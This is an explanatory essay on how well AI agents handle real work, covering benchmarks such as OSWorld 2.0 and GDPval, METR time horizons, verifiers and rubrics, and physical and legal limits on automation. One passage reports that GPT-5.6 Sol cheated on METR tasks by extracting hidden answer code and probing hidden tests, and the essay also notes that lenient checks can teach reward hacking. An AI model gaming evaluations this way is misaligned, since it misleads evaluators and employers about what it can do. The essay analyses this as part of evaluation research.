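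Trained annotators wrote about 90% of these tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. XLANG Lab matched the tasks to families of occupations afterward and didn't use occupation to select them. The tasks cover research, creative production, engineering, finance and administration, but fewer of them come directly from a professional's own work than in the other tests. For quality control, two people completed each task themselves.

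A program, with some help from a language model, checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the two resulting scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks that earn the full score, and partial accuracy is the average score across all tasks. In the best run at launch, in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial accuracy of 54.8%.

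Since the completed tasks each contribute a full point, the other 79.4% must have averaged about 43%:

(54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4 ≈ 0.43

An agent that fills in nearly all of the expense claim but misses the late email can earn most of the checkpoints. The company would still receive a wrong claim, and an employee would have to find the error. Partial credit is useful to developers because it shows improvement before agents can finish the job. But someone who reads 54.8% as the share of office tasks AI can complete will overestimate that share by more than a factor of two.

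The two scores can also rank models differently. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reported that Qwen-CUA-Max, a model built for computer use, completed 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%. It completed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 but had a slightly lower partial score. The difference in completion is less than one task out of 108, so it isn't evidence of progress.

Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes.

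Opus 4.8 was also expensive, costing about $72 per task in its best run, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. The tasks took people a median of 1.6 hours, so most employers could pay a person less. That could change quickly if prices fall or AI completes more of the tasks.

Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This score again includes partial credit, so it measures how much of a scoring guide the models satisfied, not how many tasks they finished. The result is a good sign for AI's abilities because the models had to gather context and work to the same standards as Epoch's employees. But Epoch is a small research institute, and much of its work resembles what AI companies train their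 models to do.

### Which jobs Claude's successes would cover

These tests all rely on tasks that researchers selected. Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for and estimate how much of each job that would cover. Anthropic (2026) did this in the January edition of its *Economic Index*, using a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million records from business customers in November 2025.

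Anthropic matches each conversation to an O\*NET task. In earlier reports, it counted how many of an occupation's tasks appeared in the data at all. Combining its reports, it finds that people have used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36%. This measure gives a task that takes ten minutes a month the same weight as one that fills most of the week, and counts a failed attempt the same as a success.

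The January report adds "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective coverage = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ

Here *t₁* is the share of working time spent on the first task and *s₁* is Claude's success rate on it. Tasks that don't appear in the data add nothing.

Data entry workers have one of the highest scores, even though people had used Claude for only two of the occupation's nine tasks. One of the two, reading documents and entering their contents, takes up most of the job. As a hypothetical example, if that task filled 70% of the day and Claude succeeded at it 80% of the time, it alone would account for 56% of the day. Medical transcriptionists and radiologists also score higher than a count of tasks would suggest. Radiologists do because they spend so much of their time interpreting images and writing reports.

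Half of microbiologists' tasks appear in the data, but their effective coverage is lower because the data doesn't include their most time-consuming task, hands-on research with laboratory equipment. Anthropic finds that occupations with nearly all their tasks in the data also tend to have lower effective coverage than their share of tasks, because Claude fails at some tasks and others take little time.

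The radiologists' score needs particular caution because Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, and nobody compares its reading of a scan with what doctors later find. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks by their content, so a patient's question about her own scan could count towards a radiologist's work. Anthropic raises a similar problem with teachers, since a conversation about a lecture may not reduce the time anyone spends lecturing.

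People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid those they expect it to fail, the success rates will be too high for the job as a whole. Effective coverage uses data from the chat service, where users can correct Claude. Claude succeeded in 67% of those conversations but only 49% of the business records, each of which shows one request and one response. Effective coverage is therefore closer to what a worker could do with Claude's help than to what Claude could do in the worker's place. The data also predates Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models would presumably cover more.

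When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining work can be easier or harder. Anthropic estimates that without the tasks Claude covers, travel agents would do less planning and spend more of their time issuing tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would no longer do bookkeeping but would still handle negotiations, which require more skill. In both cases employers would still need people, though perhaps fewer of them.

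### How much of the occupational list the tests reach

GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the US wage statistics that OpenAI used, or about 5%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI that adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. Together the two sets cover 80 occupations, or just under 10%. The paper releases the new tasks for future research, but its own results use only the GDPval tasks. APEX-Agents covers three occupations, so including it would bring the total to at most 83 occupations.

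By pay, the share is larger. OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages, and its 44 earn about $3 trillion a year between them.

This count can't include three benchmarks because they don't match their tasks to individual occupations. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work, and Mazeika and colleagues found O\*NET a poor fit for one-off projects. OSWorld 2.0 matches its tasks only to broad groups of occupations. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

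GDPval's public set also tests only a small part of the work in the occupations it covers. It has five tasks for each occupation, so a law firm that looked up GDPval's result for lawyers would be relying on five pieces of legal work. Together, the public tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 presumably belong to the 44 occupations, since O\*NET lists far more tasks than that.

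Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, but only ones that a language model could attempt in text. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks based on O\*NET, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is evidence that progress isn't confined to programming, although a study limited to text can't show whether it extends to the drawings, videos and web forms on which agents often failed.

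What a benchmark grades matters as much as how many occupations it covers. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, which accompanies a 2026 position paper on benchmarks for knowledge work, sorts 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection, advising and coordination. For each activity, it lists the "proxies" that benchmarks commonly test instead, such as a chat response for advising and a classification or checklist for inspection.

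A model that looks at photographs of the bakery's new kitchen and correctly decides that the kitchen breaks a hygiene rule would pass a test of classification. A health inspector would also need to record evidence for the decision, stay within her legal powers and hand the case to whoever makes sure the bakery fixes the problem. Under the taxonomy, a correct final answer may be enough for a calculation, but inspection, advising, investigation and coordination often also depend on these other results.

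Teaching, advising, coordinating and representing others account for 2,435 of the statements, or about a fifth. These activities usually involve another person, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude most of this contact with others. This is a share of the statements, not of hours worked, and the taxonomy had already excluded manual and routine clerical tasks.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a digital profession. In Mercor's own survey, which supports their argument, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers said they spent 47% of their time on the core activities that APEX-Agents draws on. Passing every task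 would not show whether an agent could handle the meetings, messages and administration that take up much of the rest.

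## Why checkable work is automated before work that must be right every time

Three people must judge each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, while a programmer can often find out whether code works by running a test suite for a few seconds. In AI research, a verifier is any procedure that checks whether an output is right. Test suites, timers and expert reviews are all verifiers, but they differ greatly in speed and cost. A fast, cheap verifier helps automate work because developers can use it to train models on huge numbers of problems, and users can use it to discard failed attempts.

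### Training on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring behaviour more likely, so developers need a way to score what the model does. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program assigns the scores by checking the model's answers. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, and the model reaches it in two of eight attempts. Those two attempts score 1 and the other six score 0. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make reasoning like that in the two successful attempts slightly more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts or show the model how to solve the problem.

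*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas that suit this method: mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions whose answers are in a database, and games with a winner. Apart from programming, few occupations consist mainly of such problems.

A person can't easily replace the scoring program, because training requires so many scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in runs of roughly three hours, and each run required scores for about 61,000 answers. In OpenAI's GDPval study, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one piece of professional work. At that rate, one expert would need more than 50 years of full-time work to review 61,000 pieces.

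Models have made some of their most striking gains on tasks that programs can score. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of math problems that take experts hours or days. The best score rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025, and later models have scored far higher. This pattern may be partly an illusion, because benchmarks need answers that someone can check, so progress on other kinds of work is harder to see.

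### Ten tries at one task, or ten tasks in a row

Suppose an agent that tries to make a program faster succeeds in half its attempts. An engineer can let it try ten times, run the tests and keep a version that passes. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 50%, ten attempts give at least one success 99.9% of the time.

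Now suppose an equally capable agent prepares ten clients' tax returns and sends them off without anyone checking them. All ten have to be right, and the chance of that is pⁿ, or 0.1%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 | 10 successes in a row | 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically none |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 10.7% | practically none |
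| 99% | over 99.99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time is barely more useful to the engineer than one that succeeds half the time, though it saves her some computing power. The accountant might consider using the first agent but couldn't use the second.

It also helps that the engineer can undo her work. A failed version of her program wastes some chip time, while a wrong tax return may lead to a fine. She still has to catch a failure before it does any harm, and she can do that by testing the code before anyone uses it.

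The 99.9% is too optimistic for many tasks because attempts at the same task aren't independent, as the repeated runs in APEX-Agents showed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had even odds on those, it would solve about 50% of all the tasks with one attempt at each, but only about 67% with ten. A search like AlphaEvolve's partly avoids this problem because each attempt can build on earlier ones.

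People make mistakes too, so an employer deciding whether to replace a worker should compare the agent's error rate with the worker's. But most workers who got half their tasks wrong would lose their jobs.

### When the check passes wrong work

An imperfect verifier removes much of the benefit of trying again. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at some hard problems, and 10% of them are right. The check passes 90% of the right ones, which is 90 attempts. If it also passes 10% of the 900 wrong ones, that is another 90, and half of the accepted work is wrong. If the check passes only 0.1% of the wrong attempts, about one gets through, and about 1% of the accepted work is wrong. In general,

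share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that are right, *t* is the share of right attempts that pass the check, and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that pass.

Making more attempts doesn't change this share, because each new batch brings false passes in the same proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits accuracy, however much computing power goes into retrying. The paper uses two sets of programming problems whose tests catch only some mistakes. Models that were less accurate on single attempts produced more false passes, so retrying could not raise a weak model to the level of a sufficiently strong one. Once the researchers counted the harm done by false passes, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten.

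Retrying is least useful on the hardest problems. If only 1% of attempts are right, a check that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept about eleven wrong answers for every right one.

A check that wrongly rejects good work does much less damage than one that wrongly accepts bad work. Suppose a check passes only 45% of the right attempts instead of 90%, but still passes 0.1% of the wrong ones. The agent then needs about twice as many attempts to get an answer accepted, but only about 2% of the accepted work is wrong. If attempts take little time and compute, an engineer should prefer a check that is too strict to one that is too lenient.

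Many real checks are too lenient. Maintainers who reviewed AI-generated code for METR would have rejected roughly half of the code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a program that compares only final answers will pass it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with human marking and found a gap that persisted however many attempts the models made. A proof checker such as Lean catches bad reasoning by checking every step, but someone has to state the problem in a form it can check.

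False passes also affect training, where they reward the model for wrong work and can teach it reward hacking.

### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

A single model has several time horizons, one for each success rate, and comparing them gives some idea of what reliability costs. To measure them, METR hires skilled people to do its tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

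odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 at a 50% success rate, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%. Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope for the original task suite implies that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

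In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so a task had to be 10.7 times shorter for the odds of success to rise from 1 to 4. Raising the odds from 1 to 99 takes about 3.3 steps of that size, because 4 to the power of 3.3 is about 99. On the fitted curve, therefore,

99% horizon = 50% horizon × (80% horizon / 50% horizon)^3.31

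| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | about 4 minutes |

The last column is an illustration that goes well beyond METR's data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Small changes in the inputs also change the estimates a lot. Using Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would raise its implied 99% horizon to about 10 minutes. Using METR's average slope would raise Opus 4.5's implied 99% horizon from 7 seconds to about a minute and a half.

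The logistic curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a particular problem for the 7-second estimate, because that calculation extends the logistic curve down from 27 minutes through the flat region.

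Data on long tasks are also sparse. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* notes that the model solved none of the tasks between 16 and 32 hours, although the curve implied it should solve about a quarter. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31. The Decoder reports that just five take 16 hours or more.

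A 50% success rate is often enough for work that can be checked easily and accurately. But a graph that requires only 50% success can't show whether an agent is fit for work that nobody checks. Marcus is right about this in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he argues that such a graph gives no information about reliability, which he regards as the key problem with generative AI.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If a model's 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, as METR's average slope implies, the 99% horizon must double between seven and eight times to reach the current 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four.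 AI would then take about two and a half years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time if horizons double every four months, or about four and a half years if they double every seven. Either estimate could be too short for real work, since Naam finds much slower growth in the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete reliably.

### One model with three time horizons

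METR's horizons themselves depend on a verifier, which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

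If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the longer trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

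People had to review the suspicious runs to get the 11.3-hour figure. An employer who relied on the automatic scores alone would have thought the agent could handle tasks more than 20 times as long.

Even an accurate score on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to how well AI can do many kinds of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks extremely unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few depend on using a limited resource efficiently, and very few are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake can ruin the result. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion goes too far for programming, where many real tasks do have tests and a failed attempt does little harm. The objection is stronger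 for the accountant's tax returns. METR has also found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### Does the skill carry over?

The shortage of fast verifiers would matter less if training on checkable problems also made models good at everything else. Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the prompts and the source of the score. In some runs, the score came from a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one. In others, it came from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's preferences between answers, which rated the whole response. The table gives the percentage of mathematics and programming problems solved and, for open-ended chat, how often another language model preferred the response over one from an early GPT-4.

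| Training prompts and source of score | Mathematics | Short programs | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Many academic subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Many academic subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved the model's programming, although the prompts contained almost no code, and more than doubled its score on open-ended chat. But the chat score levelled off. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 65.0 on chat, so more of the same training didn't help. Scoring higher required a reward model and more varied prompts.

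In the last row, a model trained only on chat, without ever seeing a correct answer, did almost as well in mathematics and code as the one trained on checked mathematics. This is some evidence against the view that AI is good at both because programs can check them. The model trained on checked mathematics still solved more of the hardest competition problems, 14.3% compared with 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on.

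This experiment used small models that gave a single response to each prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a frontier model trains on tasks that last for hours. Chat is also an easy case for a reward model, because a reader can usually tell straight away which of two replies is more helpful. Judging which of two legal opinions would hold up in court requires doing much of the legal work again.

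Another approach is to turn open-ended work into something a program can check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has the model choose between candidate answers, one of which is labelled correct, so the program only has to compare the model's choice with the label. Someone still has to decide which answer is better, and a model that recognises a good answer may not be able to write one.

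### Rubrics as verifiers

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. For a letter advising a tenant, a lawyer might give a weight of 0.4 to stating the right deadline, 0.4 to citing the right law and 0.2 to using plain language. A language model then decides whether the letter meets each criterion, and the score is

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where each *w* is a weight and each *c* is 1 if the letter meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A clear letter with the right deadline and the wrong law would score 0.6. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training with an ordinary verifier is the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches the known one.

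According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, rubrics can replace or supplement verifiers. One system, QuRL, builds a rubric for each open-ended question from material on the web. Another study found that training with verifiers for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. In mathematics training, rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that leads to the right answer, which checking only the final answer would miss.

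Training on rubrics could therefore extend rapid progress to much professional work, which weakens any argument that AI will stay confined to subjects with answer keys. How far it extends depends on the grading models' error rates. An AI grader closely matched human experts in APEX-Agents, where most answers were short and the criteria precise, but AI judges were far too generous on the Remote Labor Index's designs and videos. A rubric also covers only what its author thought of. The tenant's letter could score 1.0 and still be bad advice if the rubric overlooked an attachment in which she mentioned that she had already signed an agreement to leave.

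### The parts of AI research that are hard to check

If verifiers explain much of AI's strength in engineering, AI should do worse on research that nobody can score quickly. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

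However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. This suggests AI is behind on such work but catching up, although a model's work can evidently clear "the bar" without being an evaluation METR would want to use. The ratings also come from a small group of specialists judging their own kind of work.

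OpenAI's figures fit the explanation less well. Agents succeeded nearly three times as often at communication as at writing code for serving finished models, though communication has no test suite. If checkability were all that mattered, they should have done better at the code. Part of the difference may come from how successes were counted, because a bad summary is more likely than broken code to be mistaken for a success. But serving code also has to meet demands that make it hard to write, even when it is easy to test.

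Using a computer by sight is a clearer exception. Programs can check whether an agent has filled in a form correctly, but when METR compared domains in 2025, it found horizons for such tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. Computer use has improved a great deal since then, but the results show that automatic checking isn't enough if the model lacks a basic ability the task requires, or if developers haven't yet trained it much on that kind of task.

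Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. Experts have to read and score the work, and METR can't collect thousands of scores for every new model.

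## What a job contains beyond tasks done on a computer

Many occupations combine desk work with physical work, contact with people and legal duties. Faster ways of checking work could help developers train AI to prepare tax returns, but not to lift a patient out of bed. AI replaces a worker only if it can do every part of the job, or if the employer gives the rest to other people.

When employers reorganize jobs, people can lose work long before AI can do any job completely. Suppose a firm has five accountants who each work 40 hours a week, and AI saves each of them 60% of those hours, even after the time they spend checking its output. Two people could do the remaining 80 hours of work. If the five worked alone for different employers, each employer would still need someone for 16 hours a week. But if cheaper accounting brought the firm two and a half times as much work, it would need all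 five again.

### How much working time is digital

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a working paper from George Washington University (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), estimates how much US working time involves each kind of obstacle. It splits O\*NET's tasks into 23,850 activities, so diagnosing a faulty heating system is rated separately from repairing it. Three language models rated each activity for the reasoning it requires, its physical demands, and the rules about who may do it. The paper then weights the ratings by the number of people in each occupation and the time they spend on each task.

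By this estimate, 48.9% of working time goes to activities that people can do entirely on a computer. Another 14.8% requires seeing or moving around a physical place without handling objects, and the remaining 36.3% requires handling objects. The 48.9% is not the share of jobs that people could do from home. For example, a site manager who spends half the week at a desk adds to that figure but still has to be on site for the other half.

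About 40% of working time is spent on digital work that needs no more than ordinary judgement and faces no professional or legal restriction. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe this work as within AI's current reach, but their March 2026 timeline puts only 16.2% of working time within reach "now" and the rest of that 40% about a year away.

These percentages also measure how much AI could help workers, not whether it could replace them. Each rating is an estimate of what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends on an activity. If AI halves the time an accountant spends on a report, the accountant still has to do the rest. The ratings were fairly stable when Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga repeated the process on a sample, but the three language models that produced them were trained on similar text and may share the same mistakes about what the work involves.

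### Physical work

Robots do best where people have arranged the workspace for them. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite humanoid robots that loaded 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory and put more than 99% of them in the right place. But they report that the most promising general-purpose models for controlling robots have success rates 20–50% lower in situations unlike their training. Workers on a hospital ward or a building site face such situations all day. Driverless taxis are the main exception, with more than 450,000 paid rides a week from Waymo alone.

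Spending on AI is also concentrated in information work. Cai and colleagues combined data on AI software with a worldwide count of 20.8 million robots and estimated that information work accounts for 72% of the market value of AI in use and physical work for 12%.

AI can still change who does a physical job. One of the George Washington authors diagnosed and repaired a plumbing problem at home by showing photographs to Claude, which gave him the knowledge he would otherwise have paid a plumber for. A single household repair is weak evidence about plumbing as a trade, but it shows that some physical jobs need a specialist more for her knowledge than for her manual skill.

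### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of what workers know is not written down. A plumber may recognise a failing pump by its sound, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows it. This is often called tacit knowledge, and a model trained on text can learn only the part that people have written down.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think AI may eventually have the advantage in professional judgement, because they regard much of it as pattern recognition built up from past cases. A doctor sees only a few thousand patients in a career, while a model can train on the records of millions. This advantage is plausible where the records contain the information that mattered. But a model can't learn what the plumber heard from invoices that list only "replaced pump", however many it trains on.

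In one trial, AI assistance made new customer service agents 30–35% more productive but barely helped the best ones, which suggests that the AI passed on some of what experienced agents knew. Customer service is a favourable case for learning from experienced workers, though, because much of the work consists of conversations that a company can record in full. In another experiment, people who used AI produced correct work without coming to understand it. An employer that relies on AI like this may later have too few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

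Not knowing a particular workplace is a more ordinary version of the same problem, as in the Anthropic engineer's "cold start problem". A new employee also starts without this knowledge, but picks it up over months of meetings, overheard conversations and mistakes.

### Dealing with people

AI already talks to people on a huge scale. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications by their main activity, and answering questions, conversing and teaching a skill were among the most common. They found none whose main activity was collaborating, conferring, treating a patient, assigning work or authorising something.

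In most of these activities, the other person needs more than information. A supplier who negotiates with a buyer wants to know that the buyer can commit her company to a deal, and a junior employee follows an instruction because the manager has the authority to give it. An AI system can draft the offer or the instruction, but it has only the authority people give it. The count may exaggerate the gap, because an application that summarises meetings helps people confer but would probably be counted as summarising.

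Some customers also prefer a person to an AI. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect this preference to fade within one to three years where AI is far cheaper, and mention tutoring, therapy and financial guidance. The preference may well last longer where clients value the relationship itself.

### Licences and liability

In the same classification, professional standards or the risk of liability restrict 11.5% of US working time. Statutes restrict another 8.0%, including time spent giving controlled drugs and signing off a company's accounts. A further 0.1% goes to work that needs a human by definition, such as giving sworn testimony or sentencing a defendant.

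Removing the rules would open up less work than these figures suggest. Without any restrictions, the share of working time that is digital and needs only ordinary judgement rises from 40.2% to 44.7%. Most of the restricted work also requires physical presence or expert knowledge, so an agent couldn't do it even if the law allowed it.

The rules limit using AI to replace people more than using it to help them. The classification counts an activity as restricted only if the rules limit a licensed professional's use of AI. A doctor who uses AI to help interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis, so a law that requires a doctor may not stop her. An employer who wanted to replace the doctor with AI would face the full restriction.

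Figures on health care support this distinction. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of US Census Bureau data by the consultant Kent Applied, reports that 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance, a heavily licensed sector, used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Nursing and residential care facilities, where much of the work is physical, used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

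### A nurse and a machine-learning engineer

The table below sorts some typical tasks of a hospital nurse and an engineer at an AI company by whether the AI agents of late 2026 can do them. The sorting is a rough judgement, and agents can still fail at tasks marked "can do", even at monitoring training runs, the task OpenAI's agents do best.

| An agent | Nurse | Machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
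| Can do | Book follow-up appointments; reorder supplies | Monitor a training run and report problems; answer a colleague's technical question |
| Can do only under review | Check a prescription for drug interactions; draft a patient's record; flag worrying readings from a monitor | Change the training program; build a training environment; run a set of experiments and write up the results |
| Cannot do | Give an injection; wash and turn a patient; calm a frightened relative at the bedside; answer to the licensing board for a mistake | Answer to the company for a decision to spend two months of computing power |

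If agents could reliably do everything in the middle row on their own, the engineer would have little left to do except choose the work and take responsibility for it. The nurse would spend less time on records, but the ward would still need someone at every bedside. An agent faces two obstacles to injecting a controlled drug, because the task requires a licence as well as hands.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that AI could nevertheless reduce the number of nurses a hospital needs. In their example, 80% of a nurse's tasks need no licence, so AI could speed those up and each nurse could care for more patients. This overstates the effect, because a language model can't do some of the tasks that may need no licence, such as turning a patient in bed. The licensed share is also uncertain, since the models' estimates of how much work the rules really restrict ranged from 11% to 44% across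 the same 18 occupations.

### Why AI companies adopt AI faster

The engineer's employer is also unusually well placed to use agents. An AI company's staff can use its new models before release, and the company doesn't pay the prices it charges customers. At those prices, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $12,000 worth of AI a month in mid-August. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the top 1% of AI spenders tracked by Ramp, a business payments company, spent $7,205 per employee that month. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one covers researchers and the other covers whole companies.

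Most of an AI company's work exists as text and code, including experiments, error logs and many of the arguments about what to do next. An agent can read all of this if someone gives it access. At a building firm, much of the equivalent information is on paper, in the foreman's head or on the site.

AI researchers can tolerate an agent's failed experiments in a way that a hospital can't tolerate a wrong dose. An agent that works well also speeds up an AI company's research on its next model and gives the company something to sell. If the agent works badly, the company already employs people who can fix it.

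These advantages belong partly to software work in general. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite data from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, showing that the AI-assisted share of merged pull requests at 259 companies rose from 14% in June 2024 to 51% in May 2025. Those companies couldn't all have been training frontier models, but their programmers had the same kind of digital work and automated tests. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that the software profession built those tests over decades, and that other professions could build equivalents, such as programs that check the citations in a legal filing.

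Nolan reports that the economist Ben Moll thinks people in the AI industry predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy. Someone who sees agents take over most of the coding around her could easily make that mistake. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to keep improving very fast and to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

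### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November.

The November figure is not fully comparable with the earlier ones. After an executive order in September, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", with the old name in brackets. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% after the change. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise, but if some of those firms do use AI, the 25.0% figure is slightly too low.

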